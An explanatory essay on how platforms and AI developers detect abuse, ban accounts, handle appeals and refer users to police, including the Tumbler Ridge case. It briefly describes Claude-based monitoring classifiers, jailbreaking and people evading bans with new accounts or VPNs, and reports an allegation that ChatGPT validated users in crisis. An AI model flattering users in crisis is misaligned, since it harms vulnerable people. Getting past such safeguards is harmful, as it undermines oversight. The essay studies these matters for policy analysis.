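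ChatGPT also had about four times as many weekly users as a year earlier. Reported content per user still rose nearly sixfold, which could reflect more abuse, better detection or more ways to upload images. OpenAI's figures don't show how much each contributed. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026.

Other companies' totals depend on similar choices. Meta (2026) told Grassley that its total fell in 2024 largely because it had begun combining copies of the same viral image into one report. A change in the law can also raise totals. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, after Congress made such reports mandatory.

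A company that searches hard will therefore look worse than one that does not search. Legislators who treat a high count as evidence of a dangerous product give companies a reason to stop searching, which the law allows, but treating it as evidence of diligence may lead companies to send more reports like Amazon's. The number of reports the police could act on would be more useful. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC for that number for AI-related reports in Georgia. Good reports do lead to arrests. According to Techdirt, police have arrested several people for making abuse images with xAI's chatbot, Grok, in some cases after reports from xAI's sister company X.

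### A father's medical photographs

Hashes can find only images that someone has already listed. To find new ones, including those made with AI, companies use classifiers, programs trained to judge what an image shows. Classifiers can mistake an innocent photograph for abuse.

Kashmir Hill described such a case in the New York Times in August 2022. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs so a doctor could look at them before a video consultation. His phone copied them to his Google account, where a classifier flagged them. Google closed the account two days after he took the pictures, and it also reported him to NCMEC.

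The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator decided that there had been no crime but had trouble telling Mark, whose email address and phone number had both come from Google and no longer worked. Mark appealed to Google and later offered it the police report, but Google refused to restore the account and stood by its decision when the Times asked.

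Human review does not always prevent such mistakes. Google had a person check the photographs, but the reviewer did not see the nurse's request. The police had Mark's messages, could see why he had taken the pictures, and cleared him. He still could not get Google to reconsider, and he lost more than ten years of email and photographs.

More companies will soon use classifiers. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 OpenAI released a free classifier for vetted organisations, along with ChatGPT warnings that pause accounts. Small companies could not easily build their own classifiers, but if many of them rely on the same one, they may all make the same mistake about the same photograph.

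### Lantern and the terrorism database

A list of hashes is little help against an adult who approaches children in conversation and never sends a known image. He might meet a child in an online game and then move the conversation to a private messaging service, so neither the game company nor the messaging company sees all of it.

In November 2023 the industry's Tech Coalition announced Lantern, a programme that lets companies share signals about suspected child-abuse offenders. A signal might be a username, an email address or a keyword that offenders use. It is not proof of abuse, and the company that receives it is supposed to investigate under its own rules before acting. In a trial, the file-storage company Mega shared web addresses that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. The figure does not show how many of the removals were mistakes.

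The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a similar database for terrorist images and videos. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database in 2016 and founded the forum the following year. When one member adds the hash of a video, the others can find copies on their own services and decide whether to remove them.

The database was useful after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours. People kept editing it to evade detection, and Facebook shared hashes of more than 800 versions with other companies.

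The legal scholar Evelyn Douek called such arrangements "content cartels" in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She mainly objects that a shared list can spread one company's error to all the others. A user who loses a post everywhere may not know that a list was involved or which company added the hash. Large companies also set standards for small ones, which may lack the staff to question an entry. Because the companies act together, their decision looks carefully considered even if only one of them made it.

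Defenders reply that companies that don't share information let abusers move to another service. If the game company bans the adult who approached a child but tells nobody, he can continue on the messaging service with the same username. Small companies would suffer most, since they cannot afford large teams of investigators. Douek accepts that companies sometimes need to cooperate, but wants outsiders to be able to check how they do it.

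Her objection is much stronger against the terrorism database than against NCMEC's list. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever posts it, and NCMEC's analysts examine it repeatedly before listing it. A video of an execution may be propaganda when one user posts it and news or evidence of a war crime when another does, but the hash is the same. The forum at first relied mainly on the United Nations' list of terrorist organisations, most of which are Islamist. It has since widened its criteria to include material such as attackers' manifestos, which journalists and researchers also quote.

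A carefully checked list does not prevent every error, as Amazon's false matches show. Each company also has to check that the file on its service really is the one on the list. Signals about people require more checking, because an email address can't show what its owner did. AI developers have begun to exchange threat information through the Frontier Model Forum. A warning about the bank trainer would probably describe him as a suspected scammer, and a developer that received it would have to read his prompts to find out that he was teaching bank staff.

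## Account bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers find many abusers by using software to scan conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that are versions of Claude. Each checks for one kind of violation, and several can monitor the same conversation in real time. If the fake investment adviser bought access to Claude, a fraud classifier might flag him on his first day, and it might also flag the bank trainer.

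### From a flag to a ban

The mildest response is to block a single reply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. Anthropic needs only to "suspect" a violation to take stronger measures, such as warning the user, slowing or limiting access, or suspending or closing the account. Suspicion is a low standard for closing an account permanently, though it is reasonable for a limit of a few hours.

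OpenAI has used an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can close the account after repeated misuse. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, the violations that could lead to closure were "typically a result of manual review". OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may review flagged content", so outsiders cannot tell whether the practice has changed or just the wording.

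Human investigators handle the more organised abusers. At Anthropic, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence* page. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its classifiers and other safeguards, and informs governments, partners and the public when it considers this relevant.

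A company can ban a scammer without knowing his name, but identifying him helps it find his other accounts and warn others about him. Such identifications are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that an attacker's skill no longer shows who he is, because AI lets one person do work that used to need a team. The account holder may also be a victim. In one case, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

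Ordinary people can send tips too, but they may not get an answer. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested the form that OpenAI offers European users. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl from Dublin and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders. They then reported harmful answers, and the group published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and OpenAI may treat a report about a scammer differently from one about the chatbot's own answers.

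### A scam network in Cambodia

Investigators at WhatsApp had more success in 2026, when they told OpenAI about suspicious activity. WhatsApp cannot normally read its users' messages because they are encrypted, but OpenAI could read what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes what the company found.

The scammers used ChatGPT to invent lovers, investment experts and police officers, to translate their messages to victims and to forge documents. They also used it to keep records of workers' debts and fines, advertise jobs in the Cambodian city of Poipet, and discuss visas. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely" came from Cambodia and that the network was "likely" based in or around Poipet, which earlier public reports had linked to scam compounds.

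OpenAI banned the accounts, took unspecified steps to stop the users from returning, and passed information to other companies and the authorities. It estimated from the scammers' own messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars. It could not verify the losses, and scammers who report to a supervisor have an obvious reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, also acknowledges that it could not verify losses from earlier scams.

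Some of the people using the accounts may have been prisoners, since conversations mentioned detention, escape attempts and the legal position of people forced to work by traffickers. Closing such a person's account may prevent some fraud, but it does not free him. The report to the authorities matters far more to him than the ban, and OpenAI has not published what the authorities did with it.

### The International Burke Institute

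In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. The users wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for social media comments mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that the author was Russian. They used VPNs to hide their location because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia.

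The institute's website listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and featured an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) sampled 36 articles linked to the site's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site attributed one, on migration, to a food scientist.

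Journalists could check this part of the case. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. It also found nothing published on the site before October 2025 in an archive of old web pages, although the site had been registered that February. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank.

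None of this proves who ran the ChatGPT accounts. The evidence that the operators were in Russia consists mainly of prompts and connection records, which only OpenAI has. OpenAI named no sponsor and said it could not determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute.

The ban probably did little damage to the operation. ChatGPT had not written the articles or country reports on the website, so the operators lost only a tool for promoting them. The promotional posts had drawn few views, though most of the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Publicity may have done more harm, because the institute depends on looking respectable and calls from reporters to its experts can damage that image.

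### What the threat reports cover

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its seven subjects are cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, the training of other models on Claude's outputs. The users included suspected state hackers, criminals, spyware vendors and propaganda offices. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

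OpenAI has published such reports since early 2024. The February 2026 edition covers romance scams, fake law firms and influence operations linked to China and Russia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes, among other things, fake American and Chinese immigrant personas that encouraged an influencer's criticism of the United States.

OpenAI's reports are also good evidence of displacement. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but his later requests to edit progress reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back a year after OpenAI first exposed it and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.

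The companies' reports include only the leads they confirmed. If WhatsApp sent OpenAI a hundred tips and ten led to scammers, the other ninety would help show how many innocent people's conversations investigators read. Neither company publishes the number of leads it could not confirm. Their reports also omit the error rate of the investigations and the records behind an attribution. Outside evidence sometimes helps. The FBI, for example, had issued its own warning about the fake law firms. But such evidence mostly confirms that the scam existed, not that the company banned the right accounts.

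### The 832 banned hackers

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Its staff compared each user's conduct with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and assessed how dangerous the user was.

Two-thirds of the users had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. The share of users Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

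Attackers may well have become more dangerous. They were using Claude less for phishing and more for work inside a victim's network, and AI agents had improved greatly during the year. But Anthropic included only accounts it had enough detail to assess thoroughly, so the increase could partly reflect a change in which accounts qualified.

Suppose Anthropic bans 1,000 hackers in each half-year, 100 of them dangerous. In the first half, its investigators document 100 of the banned hackers, 33 dangerous and 67 petty. They then get better at following the dangerous ones, and in the second half they document 56 dangerous and 44 petty. The dangerous share of the sample rises from 33% to 56%, even though dangerous hackers are still 10% of those banned. A change in the product could have a similar effect, because someone who leaves an AI agent running for hours creates a much longer record than someone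 who asks two questions.

Anthropic also assigns the risk scores itself. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques barely distinguishes them. A state-sponsored espionage operation that Anthropic stopped in 2025 used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users, but got the maximum score of 100. That score seems sensible because the operation ran with little human help, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check the others.

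The study also cannot show how common misuse is. The 832 accounts are an unknown fraction of those Anthropic banned for hacking, and the company does not know how many hackers it missed. The findings are more useful to people who defend networks, because they show what attackers try to do with AI.

### 11.4 million bans

Anthropic (2026) publishes totals for all its bans, whatever the reason. The table also includes earlier figures from the company's updates of February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

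| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.37% of the bans it issued in that period. Most of the reversed bans were presumably mistakes, though Anthropic may have let some guilty users back in. Some of the bans that stood may also have been mistakes. There were only about three or four appeals for every 100 bans, and some innocent users probably moved to another chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself and may reject good ones.

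The 10.6% probably overstates the share of all bans that were wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and people who open accounts in bulk for spam or fraud have little reason to. If it applied to every ban, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts in six months.

Bulk accounts could also make Anthropic look more accurate than it is. Suppose software had opened ten million of the 11.4 million banned accounts and nobody appealed those bans. All 42,000 reversals would then be for the other 1.4 million accounts, and Anthropic would have reversed 3% of those bans, eight times the overall rate.

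Anthropic's bans have risen nearly eightfold since 2025, from one half-year to the next, and reversals have risen nearly 25-fold. The detectors may have become less accurate, the reviewers may have become more generous, or one faulty detector may have banned thousands of people at once. Anthropic does not break its totals down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell what caused the change.

An outside reviewer could estimate the error rate much more accurately by examining 1,000 random bans. If about a tenth of them were wrong, the estimate would probably be within two percentage points of the true rate. A separate sample for each reason for banning would be better still, because the error rate could be much higher for suspected fraud than for spam.

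OpenAI discloses even less about its bans. It publishes the number of government requests for user data, including 146 for the content of accounts in the first half of 2026, but its transparency page shows no total of bans or appeals. It files separate figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, but it counts warnings as suspensions in those figures, according to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*.

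The European Commission may be able to find out how often OpenAI bans the wrong person, at least where the ban affects search. ChatGPT's designation as a very large search engine lets the Commission investigate the systems behind it, according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

### What a wrongly banned user can do

A user whom Anthropic has banned can still log in to fill out an appeal form, delete his account and export his data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. This is an improvement on Google's treatment of the San Francisco father. If Anthropic pauses a whole organisation over unusual activity, a member can ask for a review. The help page says that replies are slower than normal and gives no deadline.

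OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support staff, and it said in its report for 2024 that a person reviewed appeals against account closures. But it says only that it "may" tell users its reasons, and users who don't know the reason can hardly explain the misunderstanding. The bank trainer would need to know that his imitation scam messages were the problem before he would know to send in his course outline.

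Europeans formally have some further rights. OpenAI's cover letter mentions internal complaints and out-of-court settlement for certain decisions, but none of the six services that Appeals Centre Europe covers is an AI chatbot. Most users can get an independent review only by suing over a subscription that may cost $20 a month.

Some restrictions are hard to notice. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Users who get a worse answer without explanation will probably blame the model, and they cannot appeal a decision they do not know about.

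The 42,000 reversals are the best evidence that Anthropic bans people by mistake. Individual stories are much weaker evidence. In *None-US Claude users*, Amir6 says he woke on 17 June 2026 to find that Anthropic had suspended his account because "suspicious signals" suggested he was in an unsupported country. He said he had been a customer for more than two years, and Anthropic refunded him. Nobody has confirmed his story. A false story also spread on X, in a screenshot of a notice telling a Claude user that Anthropic had banned him and reported him to the authorities. BleepingComputer reported that Anthropic said the message wasn't real.

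### Researchers who imitate abusers

Security researchers look for weaknesses by doing much of what attackers do. Anthropic's policy allows this on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test, and within official "bug bounty" programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. The policy does not allow "jailbreaking" Claude (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards) without the company's prior authorisation.

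Account bans create a problem for outside safety researchers. To test whether Claude would help a fake investment adviser, a researcher has to write the prompts that the scammer would write. If Claude refuses, she has learned little about what a determined scammer could do. If she gets around the refusal, she has broken Anthropic's policy and may lose the account she uses for the rest of her work. She can ask for permission instead, but then the company chooses who examines it.

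Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films. He opened new accounts to continue, which policies like Anthropic's prohibit.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Klyman and other researchers proposed two "safe harbours" for people who test AI systems in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Under the legal one, AI companies would promise not to sue these testers. Under the technical one, companies would not close their accounts. The researchers suggested that universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that the companies would not alone choose whom to protect.

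Researchers also sought an exemption for testing AI systems from the American copyright law that forbids bypassing certain digital locks. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against it, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. A company's promise not to sue would therefore help only partly, because the company can still end most outside research on its models by closing accounts.

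The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's September report said he had collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into, so a record of reported flaws does not prove good faith. Companies could instead check whether the researcher registered the test beforehand, stayed away from other people's data and reported what she found. An extortionist would fail on the second point. The hardest cases would be amateurs who run tests before they think to register them.

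### Identity checks and limits by country

Anthropic addresses part of the problem by vetting people in advance. Its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program let professionals apply for looser safeguards in their own field. OpenAI has a similar program for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber. Once approved, a hospital's security team can test its network without being blocked repeatedly. Each company sets its own criteria, and an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her may find it harder to qualify.

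Anthropic also began asking some ordinary users for proof of identity in 2026. A user's copy of its help page, Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, says Anthropic is introducing the checks gradually for "a few use cases" to prevent abuse and enforce the rules. Identity checks make it harder for a banned person to return under a new email address. They also require dissidents and people with private medical questions to trust the company with their names. And they may not stop the Poipet network, whose managers could order workers to pass the checks for them.

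Both companies also restrict access by country. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also excluded companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported places such as China, wherever they operate. Anthropic fears that a government could force the parent company to hand over data or to use the models for the country's military.

Country limits are much easier to apply than a rule against fraud. OpenAI did not need to prove that the Burke Institute's promoters were deceiving anyone, because it could ban them for using ChatGPT from Russia. But the limit also excludes a Russian student who wants help with chemistry homework. She may give up at the first error message, whereas the promoters used a VPN to get around the limit. A company that looks for VPNs will catch more people like the promoters, but also travellers and office workers whose employers route their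 connections through another country.

### A rule against cruelty to Claude

Anthropic published a new version of its usage policy on 8 October 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, such as a single section on deceptive campaigns that replaces rules scattered across the old policy. The new version also introduced a new kind of rule, which from 12 November bars users from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models".

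Anthropic means its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) lists ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction, and testing or research as exceptions. These exceptions appear in the announcement but not in the rule, so a user who relied on them in a dispute would have to argue that the word "needless" implies them.

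Anthropic enforces the rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation, which some models have been able to do since August 2025. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, observes that the wording does not mention bans. However, the policy's general clause already lets Anthropic suspend or close an account over any suspected violation.

People disagree about whether the rule against needless cruelty to Claude protects anyone. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15% in 2025, while Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV reject the idea that AI could be conscious. Someone who accepts even a small chance can reasonably support the rule, since users give up almost nothing by following it. Others may still see it as harmless, or may object that a company is policing private conversations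 in which nobody gets hurt.

Anthropic's users have no vote on the policy that governs them, unlike registrars, who voted on ICANN's abuse rules, and certificate issuers, who vote on theirs. The company says it revises the policy each year based on what its models can do and on customer feedback. A user who dislikes the result can complain or leave. That may be enough for a rule this narrow, but the same procedure would let Anthropic add a rule that got thousands of people banned.

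Users got five weeks' notice, and Anthropic offers to email people when the policy changes. But many probably learned of the cruelty rule from a screenshot that the technology researcher Jane Manchun Wong posted on X, or from the news stories that followed. To see exactly what changed, users have to compare the old and new texts. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' terms, detected that Anthropic had also added warnings and limits to its list of sanctions. This is good for users if it means that fewer of them are banned without a lesser sanction first.

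Goa notes that Anthropic has not published how often Claude ends conversations. If the company began applying the cruelty rule to people who merely swear at Claude, outsiders could learn of it only from the people it punished.

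## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision to call the police

Banning a user from a chatbot does not protect the people that user might attack. In June 2025 OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account after she had conversations with the chatbot involving gun violence. She lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI did not refer her to the police, which would have meant giving them her data without a court order. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026).

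No law had required OpenAI to call anyone. The American duty to report child sexual abuse material does not cover threats of violence, and Canada's privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour.

### From the flag to the shooting

OpenAI's software first flagged the account. Staff then considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police, as OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The company decided that she had broken the rules but did not call the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

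She got round the ban by opening a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violence, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent, since more than seven months passed before the shooting. But imminence is an odd test for whether to call the police when closing an account. A therapist who decides that a patient is not dangerous yet will probably see him again next week and can reassess. Once OpenAI had banned this user, it could no longer follow her conversations, so if it didn't call the police then, in practice it never would unless it caught her coming back.

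### A looser threshold

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, described new criteria for referrals. OpenAI now accepts that a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without ever mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Suppose a student writes for weeks about hating his classmates and admiring past killers, but never names a school or a day. Under the old test, OpenAI would probably only ban him because he has no visible plan, but under the new criteria it could also call the police. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases.

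O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because the conversations are still secret. The company also made this judgement after it knew about the shooting.

She also wrote that OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the company loosened them before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked for the date of the change. If it came in the autumn of 2025, OpenAI had time to apply the new criteria to people it had already banned for violence. The letter doesn't mention such a review, which would have been much smaller than a new search of everyone's conversations and might have identified the shooter.

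OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, refer distressed users to local helplines and get better at spotting banned users who return. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the changes "cold comfort". He argued that companies should not set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them.

### What OpenAI admits and what British Columbia alleges

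OpenAI admits that it flagged the shooter's account, had people review it, banned it without telling the police and missed a second account. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, British Columbia also alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

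Other plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). O'Leary neither confirms nor denies this in the letter, writing that "we" did not identify a plan that met the threshold. That wording could fit whether the staff all agreed or managers overruled them.

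If everyone at OpenAI agreed not to call the police, the threshold was probably too strict, and the new criteria may fix the problem. But if managers overruled people who had read the conversations and thought the threat credible, they could do so again under the new criteria. A company could guard against this by letting trained reviewers contact the police themselves, or by requiring managers to record their reasons for refusing a referral.

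OpenAI's internal records could settle the question, and the plaintiffs have asked for all of them. They also want the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI has refused to give these to the province and is now trying to stop the release of thousands of messages. The risk that imitators might study the conversations is a good reason not to publish them, but lawyers and a judge could read them in confidence.

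British Columbia says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but nobody can know whether it would have. More than seven months before the attack, the police would have learned about a teenager's disturbing conversations, which may not have mentioned a target or date. They might have visited the family and asked about guns, or found no grounds to act.

### Forty-one lawsuits

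In September, 30 students and teachers who had witnessed the shooting filed suit, joining seven lawsuits from victims' families already before a federal court in California. Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November, further suits, including those of the province and the local school district, had brought the total to 41.

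OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are. Its motions described the shooting as a matter of local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (quoted in Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This suggests OpenAI may argue that others also had chances to prevent the attack. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who dealt with the account worked in California. They also have a financial reason to keep the cases there, because under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules some families might recover little more than funeral costs.

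On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases. It argued that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it protects books and video games.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, bases his argument for a duty to warn on a California case about psychotherapists. The state's best-known ruling on the subject is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In that case, a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman before he killed her. The court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the person in danger. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a role similar to a therapist's for some users, including the attacker.

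OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. This is true, and a court may hesitate to extend a professional's duty to a company with hundreds of millions of users. But the plaintiffs can go beyond the comparison with therapy and point out that employees read the conversations and, if the allegation is right, recognised the danger.

The First Amendment argument fits some of the claims better than others. British Columbia also alleges that ChatGPT tended to agree with and validate users in crisis, and a judge might treat that as a complaint about speech. The argument fits less well with the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns what the company did with information it already had.

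A ruling for the plaintiffs could encourage companies to reduce their risk by employing fewer people to look for threats, if the duty to warn arises only once staff have recognised one. The American rules on child-abuse material have the same weakness.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. By comparison, it filed more than 126,000 child-abuse reports in the first half of the year. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

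Without those details, the number is hard to interpret. It could mean that OpenAI's reviewers are careful and refer only the worst cases, or that they miss most of them. A rise in the next quarter could come from more threats, a lower threshold for referral, or more users.

OpenAI claimed that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories. The first was about cyberstalking in Florida. The second was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

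The farmer was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. That puts the start of his detention around 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the quarter whose results the story was supposed to illustrate.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked important evidence, because a message about killing a child could be part of a story the chatbot had suggested, an answer to a question it had asked, or exactly what it seems. Police cleared the San Francisco father whom Google had reported over medical photographs because they could read the messages that explained them. A company that refers someone to the police should include enough of both sides of the conversation for an investigator to either clear the person or confirm the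 suspicion.

The Brazilian case may still be a success. If the accusation is true, OpenAI's referral may have saved a boy's life, which would matter far more than the suspect's 54 days in custody. But if it is false, an innocent man was held for that time because of OpenAI's tip.

Anthropic has made two known referrals, one over a threat to its chief executive. Any company would take such a threat seriously, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a threat to a stranger.

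OpenAI has promised a report on community safety every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples. The company has not promised to publish the number of referrals by country or the number that turned out to be mistaken. The number of mistaken referrals would be especially useful, but OpenAI would need the police to tell it how each case ended.

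### One right flag in a thousand

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in a million is planning violence. The company's software catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 1,000 | 990 |
| Not planning violence | 999,999,000 | 999,999 |

The software flags about a million people, of whom 990, or roughly one in a thousand, are planning violence. Nearly all the flags are wrong because planned violence is so rare, which was also the problem with Amazon's image scans.

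The company cannot send a million names to the police, so people have to review the flags. At ten minutes each, about 100 full-time reviewers could read them all in a year, which the company can afford, but judging them correctly is much harder. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of the planners and correctly clear 99% of the others. They would refer 891 planners and about 10,000 people who were planning nothing, so only one referral in 12 would be right.

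For half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers could wrongly refer only about one in 1,100 of the innocent people they read about. These innocent people are the hardest to clear, because the software has already removed everyone who looks harmless. Those left include novelists, angry teenagers and people who say terrible things they don't mean. The reviewers need information that the software didn't use, or they will tend to make the same mistakes. They might look at months of earlier conversations, or ask a psychologist whether the user is describing a fear or an intention.

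The numbers are invented, and real software may flag far fewer people. Someone planning violence may also never carry it out, so even a correct referral doesn't always prevent an attack. But the example helps explain why OpenAI might have started with a strict threshold. Suppose that under a strict threshold, reviewers refer 500 people who are planning violence and 500 who aren't. If a looser threshold adds 200 planners and 4,000 people who are planning nothing, the company would refer 20 more innocent people for each additional planner.

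Many people would accept 4,000 referrals if each led to a polite visit from a local officer, but far fewer would if each person referred might spend 54 days in custody. A sensible threshold for referral therefore depends on how the police respond, which the company doesn't control and may know little about when the user lives abroad.

### What Canada's bill would change

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill covers large chatbots as well as social networks. It would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP.

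The text on the Parliament of Canada's website requires the guidelines to cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of a person killing or seriously injuring another. This is a low standard, since it doesn't require a plan and, unlike both of OpenAI's thresholds, doesn't require the violence to be imminent. The Commission could narrow it by describing the circumstances more exactly, and would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression. The guidelines would set out when a company "should" call the RCMP, so they would not in themselves create a duty to call.

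The duty to disclose is firmer. Each large chatbot company would have to give the Commission a safety plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for calling the police, how many times it did so, which police forces it told and in what circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances. Canadians could then compare companies' thresholds and totals, a clear improvement on a single worldwide figure in a blog post. But the bill wouldn't require companies to report how many referrals were mistaken, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

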